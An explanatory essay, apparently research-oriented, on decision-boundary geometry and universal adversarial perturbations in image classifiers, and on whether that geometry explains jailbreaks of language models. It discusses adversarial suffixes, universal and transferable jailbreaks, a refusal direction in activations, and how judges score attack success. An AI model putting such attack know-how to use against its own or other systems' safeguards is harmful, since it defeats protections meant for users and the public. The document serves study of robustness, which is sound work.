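# What decision-boundary geometry from vision explains about jailbreaks in language models

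## Decision boundaries, universal perturbations and refusals

The decision boundary of a classifier is the set of inputs at which two answers tie. In the 2010s, researchers used the shape of this boundary to explain why image classifiers fail on altered photographs that look unchanged to a person. In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues showed that a single faint pattern, laid over almost any photograph, changes the label that a neural network gives it. *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) explained this by the shape of the boundary, which is much the same around different images.

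Large language models have a weakness that looks similar. The same piece of text can get a model to answer many different requests that its developers trained it to refuse. It is an open question whether the explanation from vision also covers these "jailbreaks."

### Classifiers and distance to the boundary

A classifier is a function f that takes a list of d numbers (a point in R^d) and returns one score for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. For a colour photograph, the numbers are pixel values, and d easily exceeds 100,000. The boundary between classes i and j is the set of points z where f_i(z) = f_j(z).

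Suppose a two-dimensional example has two classes, A and B. The score for A is 3z₁ + 4z₂ and the score for B is always 10, so the boundary is the line 3z₁ + 4z₂ = 10. The point x = (4, 2) scores 20 for A and 10 for B, so its label is A.

The distance from x to the line is the gap between the scores, 10, divided by the steepness of the score difference, which here is the length of the vector (3, 4), or 5. The distance is therefore 2. The gap alone does not measure distance, because doubling every score would double the gap without moving the line. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives the shortest vector from x to the boundary of any linear classifier as −F(x)w/‖w‖², where F is the difference between the two scores and w is its vector of coefficients. In the example, this vector is (−1.2, −1.6), which moves x to (2.8, 0.4), where both scores equal 10.

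That vector is the minimal perturbation, r(x). Its length is the distance to the boundary, and its direction is the normal, which is perpendicular to the boundary. Because r(x) only reaches the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues lengthen it by 2% to get across. In the example, this gives (−1.224, −1.632), with length 2.04.

Which perturbation counts as smallest depends on the norm. So far, "length" has meant the l2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Work on images also uses the l-infinity norm, which is the largest entry, ignoring signs. The vector (−1.2, −1.6) has an l2 norm of 2 and an l-infinity norm of 1.6. The vector (−1.43, −1.43) also reaches the line, and its l-infinity norm is smaller, at 1.43, but its l2 norm is slightly above 2.

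Real networks have many classes and nonlinear boundaries. In these networks, r(x) is still the shortest vector that changes the label, and it still meets the boundary at a right angle. With many classes, it leads to the nearest of several pairwise boundaries, which may not be the one with the second-highest-scoring class. No formula gives r(x) exactly for a deep network. The DeepFool algorithm approximates it by treating the boundary as flat, taking the step given by the linear formula, and repeating from the new point until the label changes. The result is usually short but not guaranteed to be the shortest.

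### One vector for most inputs

A minimal perturbation belongs to one input, and a new image needs a new calculation. A universal perturbation is one fixed vector v for all of them. The definition from 2016 has two conditions. Write k(x) for the label of x and μ for the distribution from which the images come. Then v must satisfy

‖v‖ ≤ ξ, and

P(k(x + v) ≠ k(x)) ≥ 1 − δ for x drawn from μ.

The number ξ limits the size of v, and δ is the largest share of images that may keep their label. The second condition compares the new label with the classifier's original label, even if the original was wrong. For photographs, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set ξ at 2,000 in the l2 norm and at 10 in the l-infinity norm. The average image in their test set has norms of about 50,000 and 250, so each limit is about 4% of the corresponding norm.

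In the two-dimensional example, v = (−1.224, −1.632) flips x, (2, 3.5) and every other A point within 2.04 of the line, because a straight line has the same normal everywhere. But it pushes B points further into B. The origin, for instance, would need a step in the opposite direction, (1.2, 1.6). If half the inputs are B, no single vector can flip more than half of all inputs. For this reason, the 2017 analysis by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues uses a weaker condition for flat boundaries. It looks for a universal *direction*, where either v or −v has to change the label. This limit should matter less for jailbreaks, since the attacker only wants to move requests from refusal to answer.

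Random noise is much less effective. A random vector of length 2.04 flips x only if it points within about 11 degrees of the normal, as about 6% of directions do. When the dimension d is high, a far smaller share of directions work, because a random vector has almost no component along any given normal. The length of the noise needed to change a label grows like √d times the length of r(x). Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues put this noise length at roughly 20,000 for most of their images, ten times the universal budget. If the boundaries around different images had unrelated orientations, the best universal perturbation would have to be about that large. Since much smaller ones work, the orientations must be related.

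### How a language model handles a prompt

Software first splits a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token in the vocabulary, so a prompt of n tokens becomes a sequence of n embeddings. These pass through a stack of layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) describes the standard design, in which each layer adds two vectors to the vector at each position. One comes from attention, which brings in information from that position and earlier ones, and the other comes from a small network that processes each position separately. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation.

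Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the last position's activation can draw on the whole prompt. After the final layer, the model converts that activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws one at random, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks an unlikely token.

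A chat model's input also contains tokens that the user did not type. A chat template puts markers around the user's message and ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The input often includes a system prompt with instructions from whoever runs the service. The template tokens after the user's message are the same for every request, and the activations there can depend on the whole request before the answer begins. That makes these tokens a natural place to compare prompts. Arditi and colleagues measure their "refusal direction" there, as the difference between average activations on harmful and on harmless prompts.

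Reasoning models generate a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, so the end of the prompt no longer comes just before the answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computes activations both at the template tokens after the prompt and as an average over the reasoning.

### Refusals and jailbreaks

Developers train a chat model in stages. In an example pipeline from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, the model first learns to predict the next token of internet text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on good answers, and reinforcement learning rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer. Refusals come from the later stages. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) says that OpenAI traditionally taught its models a "refusal boundary", under which a model either complied in full or refused outright, depending on the user's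 apparent intent. Small changes of wording could change the response. For example, OpenAI's o3 model answered a neutrally phrased technical question about igniting pyrotechnics but refused a blunter request for the same information.

With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a different scheme, in which the reward is a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, each between 0 and 1. The model may answer directly, give only general guidance, or decline and suggest alternatives. The "refusal boundary" of the older scheme is a line in a policy. The name does not imply that a trained model also contains a boundary in the geometric sense, which would be a surface with a normal and a distance from any given input.

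Here, a jailbreak is an input that makes a model answer a request that its developers trained it to refuse. Defining it by its result is more useful for the comparison with vision than NIST's definition by aim, which is an attack through the prompt meant to get round restrictions on a model's outputs. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a role-play. Others are adversarial suffixes, strings of tokens that an attacker appends to the request and usually finds by automated search. An attack is universal if the same text works on many requests to the same model. This is a looser sense of the word than in vision, because it doesn't involve a vector or its size. An attack transfers if it works on a model it wasn't optimised for.

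### Counting successes

It is easy to check whether an attack changed an image classifier's label, but scoring a jailbreak requires deciding whether the response was harmful. The attack success rate is the share of tested requests for which an attack obtains a response that a judge scores as harmful. The judge may be a person, a search for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", a classifier built for the task, or a general chat model with grading instructions. Phrase matching is the crudest of these, since it can count gibberish as a success if the response contains no stock phrase.

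The measured success rate of a jailbreak can depend heavily on the judge. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared four automated judges with the majority view of three human annotators on 596 responses. A purpose-built classifier caught 97% of the harmful responses, though about one in six of the responses it flagged was harmless. Three small chat models caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. These figures imply a success rate of about 45% by the human labels, 53% by the classifier and 3% by the most lenient chat model. The chat models were small and Gao did not tune the grading instructions, so larger models or better prompts might close some of the gap.

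In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on a five-step scale from explicit refusal to full compliance, and counted the third step, partial compliance, and anything above it as harmful. Four automated judges, including the classifier that had agreed with people on 90% of Gao's set, did little better than chance on average against these labels. Part of the drop must come from selection, because the team labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged, which removes the easy refusals.

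Even a judge with a known accuracy can give misleading success rates. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), where TPR is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless responses that it flags. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the example of two models with a true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on both. The judge can report 60% for one model and 46% for the other, depending on its mix of false positives and false negatives on each.

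A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts as well as the judge. Because models sample their answers, an attack that succeeds with probability p on one try succeeds at least once in K tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. At p = 1% and K = 392, a number of tries that one published method used, this is 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, with no attack at all. Over 50 samples each at a high temperature, they counted a success on 83% of the requests. Many of those requests were mild, and an earlier study had found that the model answered 31% of them on the first attempt, but repetition alone still had a large effect. The judge's verdict can also vary from run to run, and *The Great Pretender* (2026) studies both kinds of randomness together.

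### What the vision account needs

For the geometry of image classifiers to explain jailbreaks, language models would have to meet some version of these premises:

1. One added vector. The attack amounts to adding the same v to every input, or to every internal state at some layer.
2. A small norm. That v is short compared with what it is added to, as the image perturbations were at 4%. A large enough push changes the output of almost any system, and needs no special explanation.
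3. A definite boundary. Some function of the input or the activation is zero exactly where refusing and answering tie, so that r(x) exists and has a direction.
4. Shared normals. The vectors r(x) for different prompts point in similar directions, or at least lie close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the whole space.
5. Shared curvature. There are directions along which the boundary bends towards the input for most prompts at once. In the worked example, a step parallel to the line never reaches it. If the line curved round x, a sideways step would.

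Not all five have to hold at once. The 2017 analysis by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues has two models of the boundary. The flat model treats the boundary as a plane near each input and relies on shared normals. The curved model treats it as a quadratic surface and relies on shared curvature, with no assumption about the normals. The researchers concluded that the flat model was not enough for deep image networks, and evidence of shared normals in a language model would support only that model.

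## Boundary normals shared across images

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues presented their universal perturbations at the CVPR computer vision conference in 2017. They built each perturbation vector from many small steps computed with DeepFool.

### How the algorithm works

The algorithm starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of training images one at a time. If adding v to an image x already changes its label, the algorithm moves on to the next image. Otherwise, DeepFool finds the shortest extra step that takes x + v across the boundary, and the algorithm adds this step to v. If v is now longer than the norm limit, the algorithm replaces it with the nearest vector within the limit, which means shrinking v in the l2 norm or clipping every entry that is too large in the l-infinity norm. It goes through the images repeatedly until v changes the labels of the desired share of them.

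Suppose two images in two dimensions are each one unit from their boundaries. The first changes label when v₁ ≥ 1, and the second when 0.6v₁ + 0.8v₂ ≥ 1. The algorithm starts with the first image and sets v = (1, 0). The second expression is then only 0.6, so the algorithm adds (0.24, 0.32), the shortest step that brings it to 1. The result, (1.24, 0.32), flips both images and has length 1.28. If the length limit were 1.2, the algorithm would shrink v to (1.16, 0.30), the second image would return to its old label, and the algorithm would need another pass.

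The shortest vector that flips both images is (1, 0.5), with length 1.12. The algorithm searches for one within the budget, not for the shortest.

Starting each step from x + v rather than x matters. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead summed the minimal perturbations of all the images and rescaled the result, it fooled the network far less often at the same norm. Even in the full algorithm, a new step can partly cancel earlier ones, because DeepFool doesn't take the current direction of v into account. *Fast-UAP* (2019) speeds up the algorithm by favouring steps that point in roughly the same direction as the current v.

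### Fooling rates

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed v for each of six networks from 10,000 ImageNet training images, about ten per class. They added it to the 50,000 validation images and counted how many predicted labels changed.

| Network | l2 norm 2,000 | l-infinity norm 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
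| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

The rates on the training images were within 2.5 percentage points of these, so v had hardly overfitted. These networks are old, but Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) still describe deep networks as susceptible to such perturbations in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*. They search for stronger perturbations by varying the model as well as the images.

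Even with only 500 images, fewer than one per class, the algorithm fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30% of the validation set. This suggests that the boundary near a new image is related to the boundary near the original 500.

The solution is not unique, either. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the training images and got five different vectors for GoogLeNet. The vectors looked similar, but the normalised inner product of any two was at most 0.1, so they were at least 84 degrees apart. The boundaries near different images therefore can't share just one special direction. Two random unit vectors in m dimensions typically have an inner product of about 1/√m in size, which is 0.1 when m is 100, so the five vectors could come from a shared subspace with a hundred dimensions or more.

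### The singular-value test

To look for such a subspace, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the minimal perturbation r(x) for each validation image on CaffeNet and divided it by its length to get a unit normal. They then made these unit normals the columns of a matrix N and computed its singular values.

The square of the largest singular value is the sum of the columns' squared components along the direction that makes this sum largest. The next singular value is found the same way among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on. With n columns of length 1, the squared singular values add up to n. Two identical normals have singular values 1.41 and 0, two at 60 degrees have 1.22 and 0.71, and two perpendicular ones have 1 and 1. So if the normals share a few directions, the first few singular values are large and the rest are small.

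Random vectors provide the baseline. The chart of singular values runs to 50,000, the size of the validation set, and Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, put the input dimension for ImageNet at about 150,000. Random matrix theory implies that 50,000 random unit vectors in 150,000 dimensions have singular values that decline slowly, from roughly 1.6 to 0.4. The singular values of the real normals fell much faster, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that most of the normals lie in a subspace of far lower dimension than the input.

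They then checked whether this subspace was any use for fooling the network. They took the span of the first 100 singular directions, drew a random vector of norm 2,000 from it, and added that vector to images that had played no part in finding the subspace. The results for vectors of this norm were:

- a random vector from the whole input space fooled 10% of images;
- a random vector from the 100-dimensional subspace fooled 38%;
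- the vector from the algorithm fooled 85%.

The researchers put the gap between 38% and 85% down to the algorithm's choosing a good direction where the test drew one at random.

A simple calculation suggests that 38% is about what flat boundaries would give. The paper's estimate that noise needs a norm of about 20,000 implies a typical distance to the boundary of about 51, so a vector of norm 2,000 is about 39 times as long as that distance. If the vector is drawn at random from the 100-dimensional subspace, its component along any normal in the subspace is typically 3.9 times the distance. The vector crosses a flat boundary if this component is at least as long as the distance and has the right sign, which happens about 40% of the time. But I would not rely on this match, because the same calculation predicts almost no success for random vectors from the whole space, and the measured rate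 was 10%. Some images must be much closer to the boundary than the typical one.

### The flat-model theorem

In the 2017 analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem. It has three assumptions:

1. Every image is at distance 1 from the boundary. This keeps the formulas simple, and the researchers say that the result extends easily to unequal distances.
2. There is a subspace S with m dimensions that nearly contains the normals. Projecting r(x) onto S leaves a vector of length at least 1 − ξ, for almost every image. Here ξ is not the norm budget, although the papers use the same letter for both. It measures how much of each normal lies outside S, and is 0 if all the normals lie inside.
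3. The boundary is flat enough out to a distance ρ from each image. If v is no longer than ρ and its component along r(x) is at least 1 in size, then x + v or x − v has a new label.

The conclusion is that some vector v, with length at most

ρ = √(e·m) / (δ(1 − ξ)),

changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ of images, when either v or −v counts as a success. The number e is about 2.718.

The proof fixes one image x and draws v at random from the vectors of length ρ in S. By the third assumption, v or −v succeeds if the inner product of r(x) and v is at least 1 in absolute value. Because v lies in S, only the projection of r(x) onto S contributes, and its length is at least 1 − ξ. So it is enough for a random unit vector in S to have a component of at least 1/(ρ(1 − ξ)) along the fixed direction of that projection. With the chosen ρ, this threshold equals δ/√(e·m).

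The components of a random unit vector in m dimensions are typically about 1/√m in size, well above the threshold. A lemma used in *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) shows that the component falls below the threshold with probability at most δ. This holds for every image, so a random v fools at least a fraction 1 − δ of images on average. At least one v must therefore fool at least that fraction, which proves the theorem.

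### Why the theorem gives a direction

A binary linear classifier whose inputs are all at distance 1 from the boundary meets the assumptions with m = 1 and ξ = 0. But as the earlier example with classes A and B showed, no single vector can flip more than half of the inputs if the classes are equally common. A version of the theorem that guaranteed a single vector flipping 90% of inputs would therefore be false.

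The proof does not depend on sign, because the inner products with v and −v have the same size. The singular-value test does not depend on it either, since negating a column of N leaves the singular values unchanged. Normals are therefore shared in this sense if they lie along the same few lines, whether or not they point the same way.

The theorem still implies a lower bound for single vectors. If at least one of v and −v fools each of 90% of images, then one of the two must fool at least 45%. The 85% fooling rate is much higher, and a random vector from S can't be expected to fool more than half of the images if only the nearest flat boundary matters. The algorithm must have found a direction that pushes most images across their nearest boundary with the same sign, or that takes them across other boundaries.

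The label changes in GoogLeNet suggest how this could happen. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues mapped them and found that their perturbation sent images from most classes to a few "dominant" labels, which they suspected occupy large regions of the image space. With 1,000 classes, few images start with a dominant label, so a push towards those labels can change the label of nearly all the others.

### How much the bound explains

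With m = 100, δ = 0.1 and ξ = 0, the bound is √271.8/0.1, or about 165 times the distance to the boundary. If the normals kept only half their length inside S, the bound would double to 330 times that distance. According to the result of Fawzi and colleagues, random noise needs to be about √d times the distance, or roughly 390 times. The algorithm's vector for CaffeNet was about 40 times the distance.

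So the theorem explains why universal perturbations can be smaller than noise, but not why they are as small as they are. The bound is loose partly because of the proof: for a random v in 100 dimensions, the theorem gives 165 distances, while a direct calculation gives about 80. The comparison with noise also slightly understates the reduction, because √d is the scale for a typical image, not for 90% of images. If S is the whole input space, the same formula gives about 6,400 distances, so restricting v to 100 dimensions cuts the bound by a factor of 39.

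The bigger problem is the value of m. One hundred was chosen for an experiment, but Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that the subspace containing a deep network's normals typically has more dimensions than there are classes. For ImageNet, that means over 1,000 dimensions and a bound of more than 520 distances, and the flatness assumption would also have to hold that far out. This is why they turned to the curvature of the boundary for the rest of the explanation.

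The figure of 40 distances is uncertain. *The Robustness of Deep Networks*, a review by Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), puts the average minimal perturbation for CaffeNet and GoogLeNet at a hundredth of an image's norm. That is about 500 rather than 51, which would make the universal perturbation only four distances long. The bound would then be even further from what the algorithm achieved.

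### Later tests of shared normals

If the normals mostly shared one direction, the 2017 algorithm would be unnecessary. Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues (2020) tried this shortcut in *Universalization of Any Adversarial Attack using Very Few Test Examples*. They computed attack directions for 64 images, using DeepFool and two other methods, and took the top singular vector of these directions as their universal perturbation.

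Their theorem depends on λ, the average squared component of the unit attack directions along the best single direction. If the attack on individual images always works and its longest perturbation has length ε, then for any c between 0 and √λ, a vector of length ε/c or its negative fools at least a share 1 − (1 − λ)/(1 − c²) of images. For example, when λ = 0.5 and c = 0.5, a vector of length 2ε or its negative fools at least one third of images. Like the flat-model theorem, this one does not determine which sign works.

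The top singular vector was weak. It fooled three ImageNet networks on 9% to 13% of images at 4% of the average image norm, and on 24% to 38% at 14% of the norm. The 2017 algorithm did about as badly when Kamath and colleagues gave it the same 64 images. But their own method hardly improved when given 1,024 images, while the 2017 algorithm, given 10,000, fooled networks on over 80% of images. The most widely shared direction seems to account for only a small part of the effect.

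Hidden layers may be more useful for finding universal perturbations when few images are available. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) presents a method for finding the input direction that most disturbs a chosen hidden layer across a sample of images. According to Kamath and colleagues, this method fooled networks on more than 40% of images with a sample of 64 and an l-infinity norm of 10, whereas the other 2017 algorithm fooled VGG-19 on 14% under the same limits.

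Dohmatob and colleagues generalised the theory. They criticised the 2017 theorems for requiring a subspace that lines up with the model's gradients everywhere, and for relying on curvature conditions that are hard to check. Their own bound allows exceptions for some images. Roughly, the share of images on which an attacker can fool the model by perturbing within a subspace is at least the share that are close to the boundary relative to the perturbation budget, minus the share whose gradients are weak or poorly aligned with the subspace. The bound held in experiments on small networks, including one that told handwritten 0s from 8s. However, it lets the attacker choose a different vector in the subspace for each image, so it describes a universal direction only when the subspace has one dimension.

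The same paper proves that universal perturbations can exist without any shared normals. If the images of a class filled a bounded region evenly, almost all of them would be close to its surface, because nearly all the volume is there in high dimensions. Even a random perturbation would then move most of them out. For example, a random vector of norm 2,000 would move nearly every point out of a ball of radius 50,000 in 150,000 dimensions. On CaffeNet such vectors fooled only 10% of images, so real images are evidently not spread out like this, and shared normals are still needed to explain universal perturbations.

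### What the shared directions look like

The geometric account does not explain why a network's normals are related. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) still repeats the account as background, but *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) had already listed a second family of explanations, based on the visual features that networks respond to.

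*On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (Park, Wei and colleagues, 2021) computed universal perturbations that push images towards a chosen class. When magnified, these contained recognisable patterns, such as birds and the outlines of cars, and the most recognisable patches fooled the network most often. The perturbations kept some of their effect when the team shifted them across the image. Perturbations made for a single image looked like noise, and their effect fell to chance level after a shift of more than eight pixels.

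In another experiment, the team relabelled each perturbed image with the perturbation's target class and trained new networks on the results. These networks reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs when the perturbations were made for single images, but only 23.2% when they were universal. A universal perturbation therefore seems to use only a small part of the signal available to an attack on one image.

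*Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes a related result, in which a network's scores for an image with a universal perturbation correlate strongly with its scores for the perturbation alone and only weakly with its scores for the clean image. The network responds mostly to the perturbation, even though the perturbation is faint.

These findings are compatible with the geometry and may explain it. If the same pattern raises the score for "bird" whatever else is in the picture, the gradient of that score contains the pattern near every image. The normals of the boundaries between "bird" and other classes would then share a component.

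## Curvature of image classifiers' boundaries

The flat model guarantees only universal perturbations hundreds of times longer than the distance to the boundary, but real ones are much shorter. In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explained the difference by curvature. They found that the boundary bends towards the image along a few directions, which are much the same for most images.

This seems to contradict earlier work by some of the same researchers, who had explained why networks tolerate random noise by assuming that boundaries hardly curve. Both can be true because curvature depends on direction. Near a typical image, the boundary is almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few, and a random vector has very little of its length in those few.

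### Random noise and flat boundaries

In 2016, Fawzi and colleagues studied attacks that are partly random. They picked a random subspace with m dimensions and looked for the shortest vector in it that changes the label. For a flat boundary in d dimensions, this vector is about √(d/m) times as long as the minimal perturbation r(x). The vector is pure noise when m = 1 and equals r(x) when m = d. If m is 1% of d, the vector is only about ten times as long as r(x).

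The formula was accurate for real networks. On 1,000 images for each of four networks, the average measured length was 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length, even when the subspace had only 1% as many dimensions as the full space.

Extending the formula to curved boundaries requires assuming a limit on their curvature. Curvature is measured by the largest ball that fits against the boundary without crossing it, at the point where the fit is tightest. For pure noise, the ball's radius must be at least 5d times the distance to the boundary, or about 750,000 times that distance for an ImageNet photograph. The requirement is so strict because noise travels a long way sideways before it changes the label. Even after √d times the distance to the boundary, or about 390 times, a boundary with this radius has bent away from a flat one by only a tenth of that distance.

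This radius is hard to estimate in high dimensions, so instead of computing it, Fawzi and colleagues plotted slices of the boundary, each containing r(x) and a random direction. The boundaries looked almost straight, except at junctions where two of them met. But if a boundary curves in only a handful of directions, a slice along a random direction is very unlikely to show the curvature. Such directions would violate the theorem's assumption, though its conclusion about noise could still be roughly right.

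For example, suppose that an image has 3,072 dimensions and lies at a distance d from the boundary. Suppose also that the boundary curves around the image with a radius of 2d in ten directions and is flat in the others. A sideways step along one of those ten directions reaches the boundary after about 2d. A random vector has on average only 10/3,072 of its squared length in the ten directions, so it would have to be about 35d long to reach the boundary through this curvature. If the boundary were flat everywhere, random noise would have to be about 55d long.

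### Measuring curvature

A normal section is the curve where the boundary meets a plane that contains the normal r(x) and one other direction v. Its curvature at the point nearest to the image is 1 divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the curve there.

Let F be the score of the new label minus the score of the old one, so that F is positive once the label has changed. For a direction v in the tangent plane, which is the flat surface that touches the boundary at this point, the curvature is

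vᵀHv / (‖v‖² ‖∇F‖).

Here ∇F is the gradient of F, and H is its Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. With this choice of F, positive curvature means the boundary bends towards the image. If the boundary were a sphere of radius 2 with the image inside, the curvature would be 0.5 in every direction.

The first principal direction is the direction in the tangent plane with the highest curvature. The second has the highest curvature among directions perpendicular to the first, and so on, up to d − 1 directions. The curvatures along them are the principal curvatures. In any other direction, the curvature is an average of the principal curvatures, weighted by the squared components of that direction along the principal directions. If the curvature is 0.5 along one principal direction and −0.2 along another, it is 0.15 halfway between them.

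Many image networks have piecewise flat boundaries because their units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Strictly, the curvature of such a boundary is zero on the flat pieces and undefined where they meet. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) explain in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that researchers estimate curvature from the change in the gradient between nearby points, which amounts to measuring a smoothed version of the boundary.

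### Curved directions shared across images

In *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017), Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the decision boundary's principal curvatures near each of 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They used two small networks, LeNet and Network-in-Network (NiN). In both, the large majority of the curvatures were close to zero, and a few were clearly positive or negative.

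To test whether the boundary curves in the same directions near different images, the team collected the most curved directions at 100 training images and used singular vectors to extract the common ones. They then measured LeNet's boundary near 1,000 other images and found it much more curved along the common directions than along random ones. This comparison ignored the sign of the curvature, so it does not show whether the boundary bent towards the images or away from them.

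The first 200 common directions span a subspace in which LeNet is unusually sensitive. Noise inside the subspace changed its labels much more often than noise of the same length outside. The team also calculated how much of a vector's length remains after projecting it onto the subspace:

| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
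| Perturbation found by DeepFool | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The figure for random vectors matches the expected value of about √(200/3,072), or 0.25. The difference between two photographs is much longer than an adversarial perturbation, but it lies almost entirely outside the subspace. The networks seem to tolerate large changes in most directions and only small ones in the subspace.

### The curved-model theorem

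The sign of the curvature matters for universal perturbations. Suppose an image is 1 unit from the boundary and we move it sideways, at right angles to r(x). If the boundary is a straight line or bends away from the image, the image never reaches it. If the boundary is a circle of radius 2 that curves round the image, the image reaches it after √3 (about 1.73) units in either direction, so v and −v both work.

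If the boundary curves round most images along the same directions, then a single sideways step can change most labels. The curved-model theorem of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues states this precisely. As in the flat model, every image is at distance 1 from the boundary. Write w = v − r(x) for the displacement from the nearest boundary point. In the curved model, x + v has a new label if

r(x)·w + wᵀHw/α ≥ 0, where α = ‖∇F‖/‖r(x)‖.

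Without the second term, the boundary would be flat. The paper's definition has ≤, but its proof uses ≥, which makes positive curvature bend the boundary towards the image.

The theorem has two assumptions:

1. The curved model holds near almost every image, for all v up to a length ρ.
2. There is a subspace S with m dimensions where the boundary is positively curved. More exactly, for almost every image and for all but a share β of the directions v in S, wᵀHw/α is at least κ‖w‖² for every w in the plane of r(x) and v.

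If these hold with

ρ = √(2 log(2/δ)/m)/κ + 1/√κ,

then some vector v, no longer than ρ, changes the label of at least a share 1 − δ − β of images. The logarithm is the natural one. Unlike the flat-model theorem, this gives a single vector rather than a choice between v and −v, and it assumes nothing about the normals.

#### Why κ cannot exceed 1/2

By the second assumption, x + v can keep its old label only if r(x)·w + κ‖w‖² is negative. In the plane of r(x) and v, the points that meet this condition lie inside a circle of radius 1/(2κ) that touches the boundary at the point nearest x. So κ is half the ordinary curvature, although a caption in the paper gives the radius as 1/κ.

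The circle's diameter through the nearest boundary point has length 1/κ. The image lies on this diameter, 1 unit from that point and 1/κ − 1 units from the other end. By definition, r(x) is the shortest vector that changes the label, and its length is 1, so 1/κ − 1 must be at least 1 and κ at most 1/2. If κ were 0.8, for example, the other end would be only 0.25 units away, and a step shorter than r(x) would change the label. When κ is exactly 1/2, the image is at the centre of the circle, and every step of length 1 in the plane reaches the circle.

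#### How large the bound is

The proof draws v at random from the vectors of length ρ in S. If m is large, v is probably almost perpendicular to r(x). An exactly perpendicular step leaves the circle at length √(1/κ − 1), slightly less than the 1/√κ in the formula. The formula's other term allows for vectors that point partly away from the boundary. The rest of the proof follows the one for the flat model.

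With m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the square root in the formula is about 0.245. For κ = 0.25, the bound is 0.98 + 2, or about 3.0. For κ = 0.5, it is 0.49 + 1.41, or about 1.9. The flat-model bound for the same m and δ was 165. The table gives the curved-model bound for other values, with δ = 0.1 throughout.

| κ | m = 10 | m = 100 | m = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 87.4 | 34.5 | 17.7 |
| 0.25 | 5.1 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
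| 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 1.6 |

Here the bound falls as the subspace dimension m grows, whereas in the flat model it rises. In practice, a larger subspace has to include directions in which the boundary curves less, which lowers the curvature κ.

Even weak curvature could account for the universal perturbation of CaffeNet. The required κ is about 0.01 if the distance to the network's boundary is 51, and about 0.16 if it is 500, the two earlier estimates.

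Jetley and colleagues measured an average DeepFool perturbation of 64 for AlexNet, which has almost the same design as CaffeNet. This figure favours the smaller distance. However, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did not estimate κ for CaffeNet, so the theorem shows only that curvature could produce such short universal perturbations in that network.

### The test on LeNet

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested their explanation on LeNet, again with CIFAR-10. For each of 100 training images, they computed the Hessian, restricted to the tangent plane, at the nearest boundary point. They then averaged the 100 matrices and used the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the basis of a subspace.

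Averaging picks out the curved directions that the images share. If the gradients are equally long, a curvature of 0.5 along the same direction at all 100 images is still 0.5 in the average. If only one image has that curvature and the others are flat in that direction, the average is 0.005.

The researchers checked the curvature near each of 1,000 validation images. When m was small, the average curvature over random directions in the subspace was clearly positive. They then drew random vectors from the subspace and scaled them to a fifth of the length at which ordinary noise fools a classifier on most images. When m was small, these vectors fooled LeNet on nearly 85% of unseen images. The original algorithm for universal perturbations did about as well, but it needed at least 2,000 training images. Random vectors from a subspace of normals, scaled to the same length, did worse.

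A success rate of 85% is difficult to explain with flat boundaries. If only the nearest boundary mattered and it were flat, at most one of v and −v could cross it, so random vectors would fool at most half of the images on average. A boundary that curves around the image can let both succeed. Flat boundaries with other classes could also raise the rate above half, so the result doesn't prove that curvature is responsible. But those other boundaries could also have helped vectors from the subspace of normals, which fooled fewer images.

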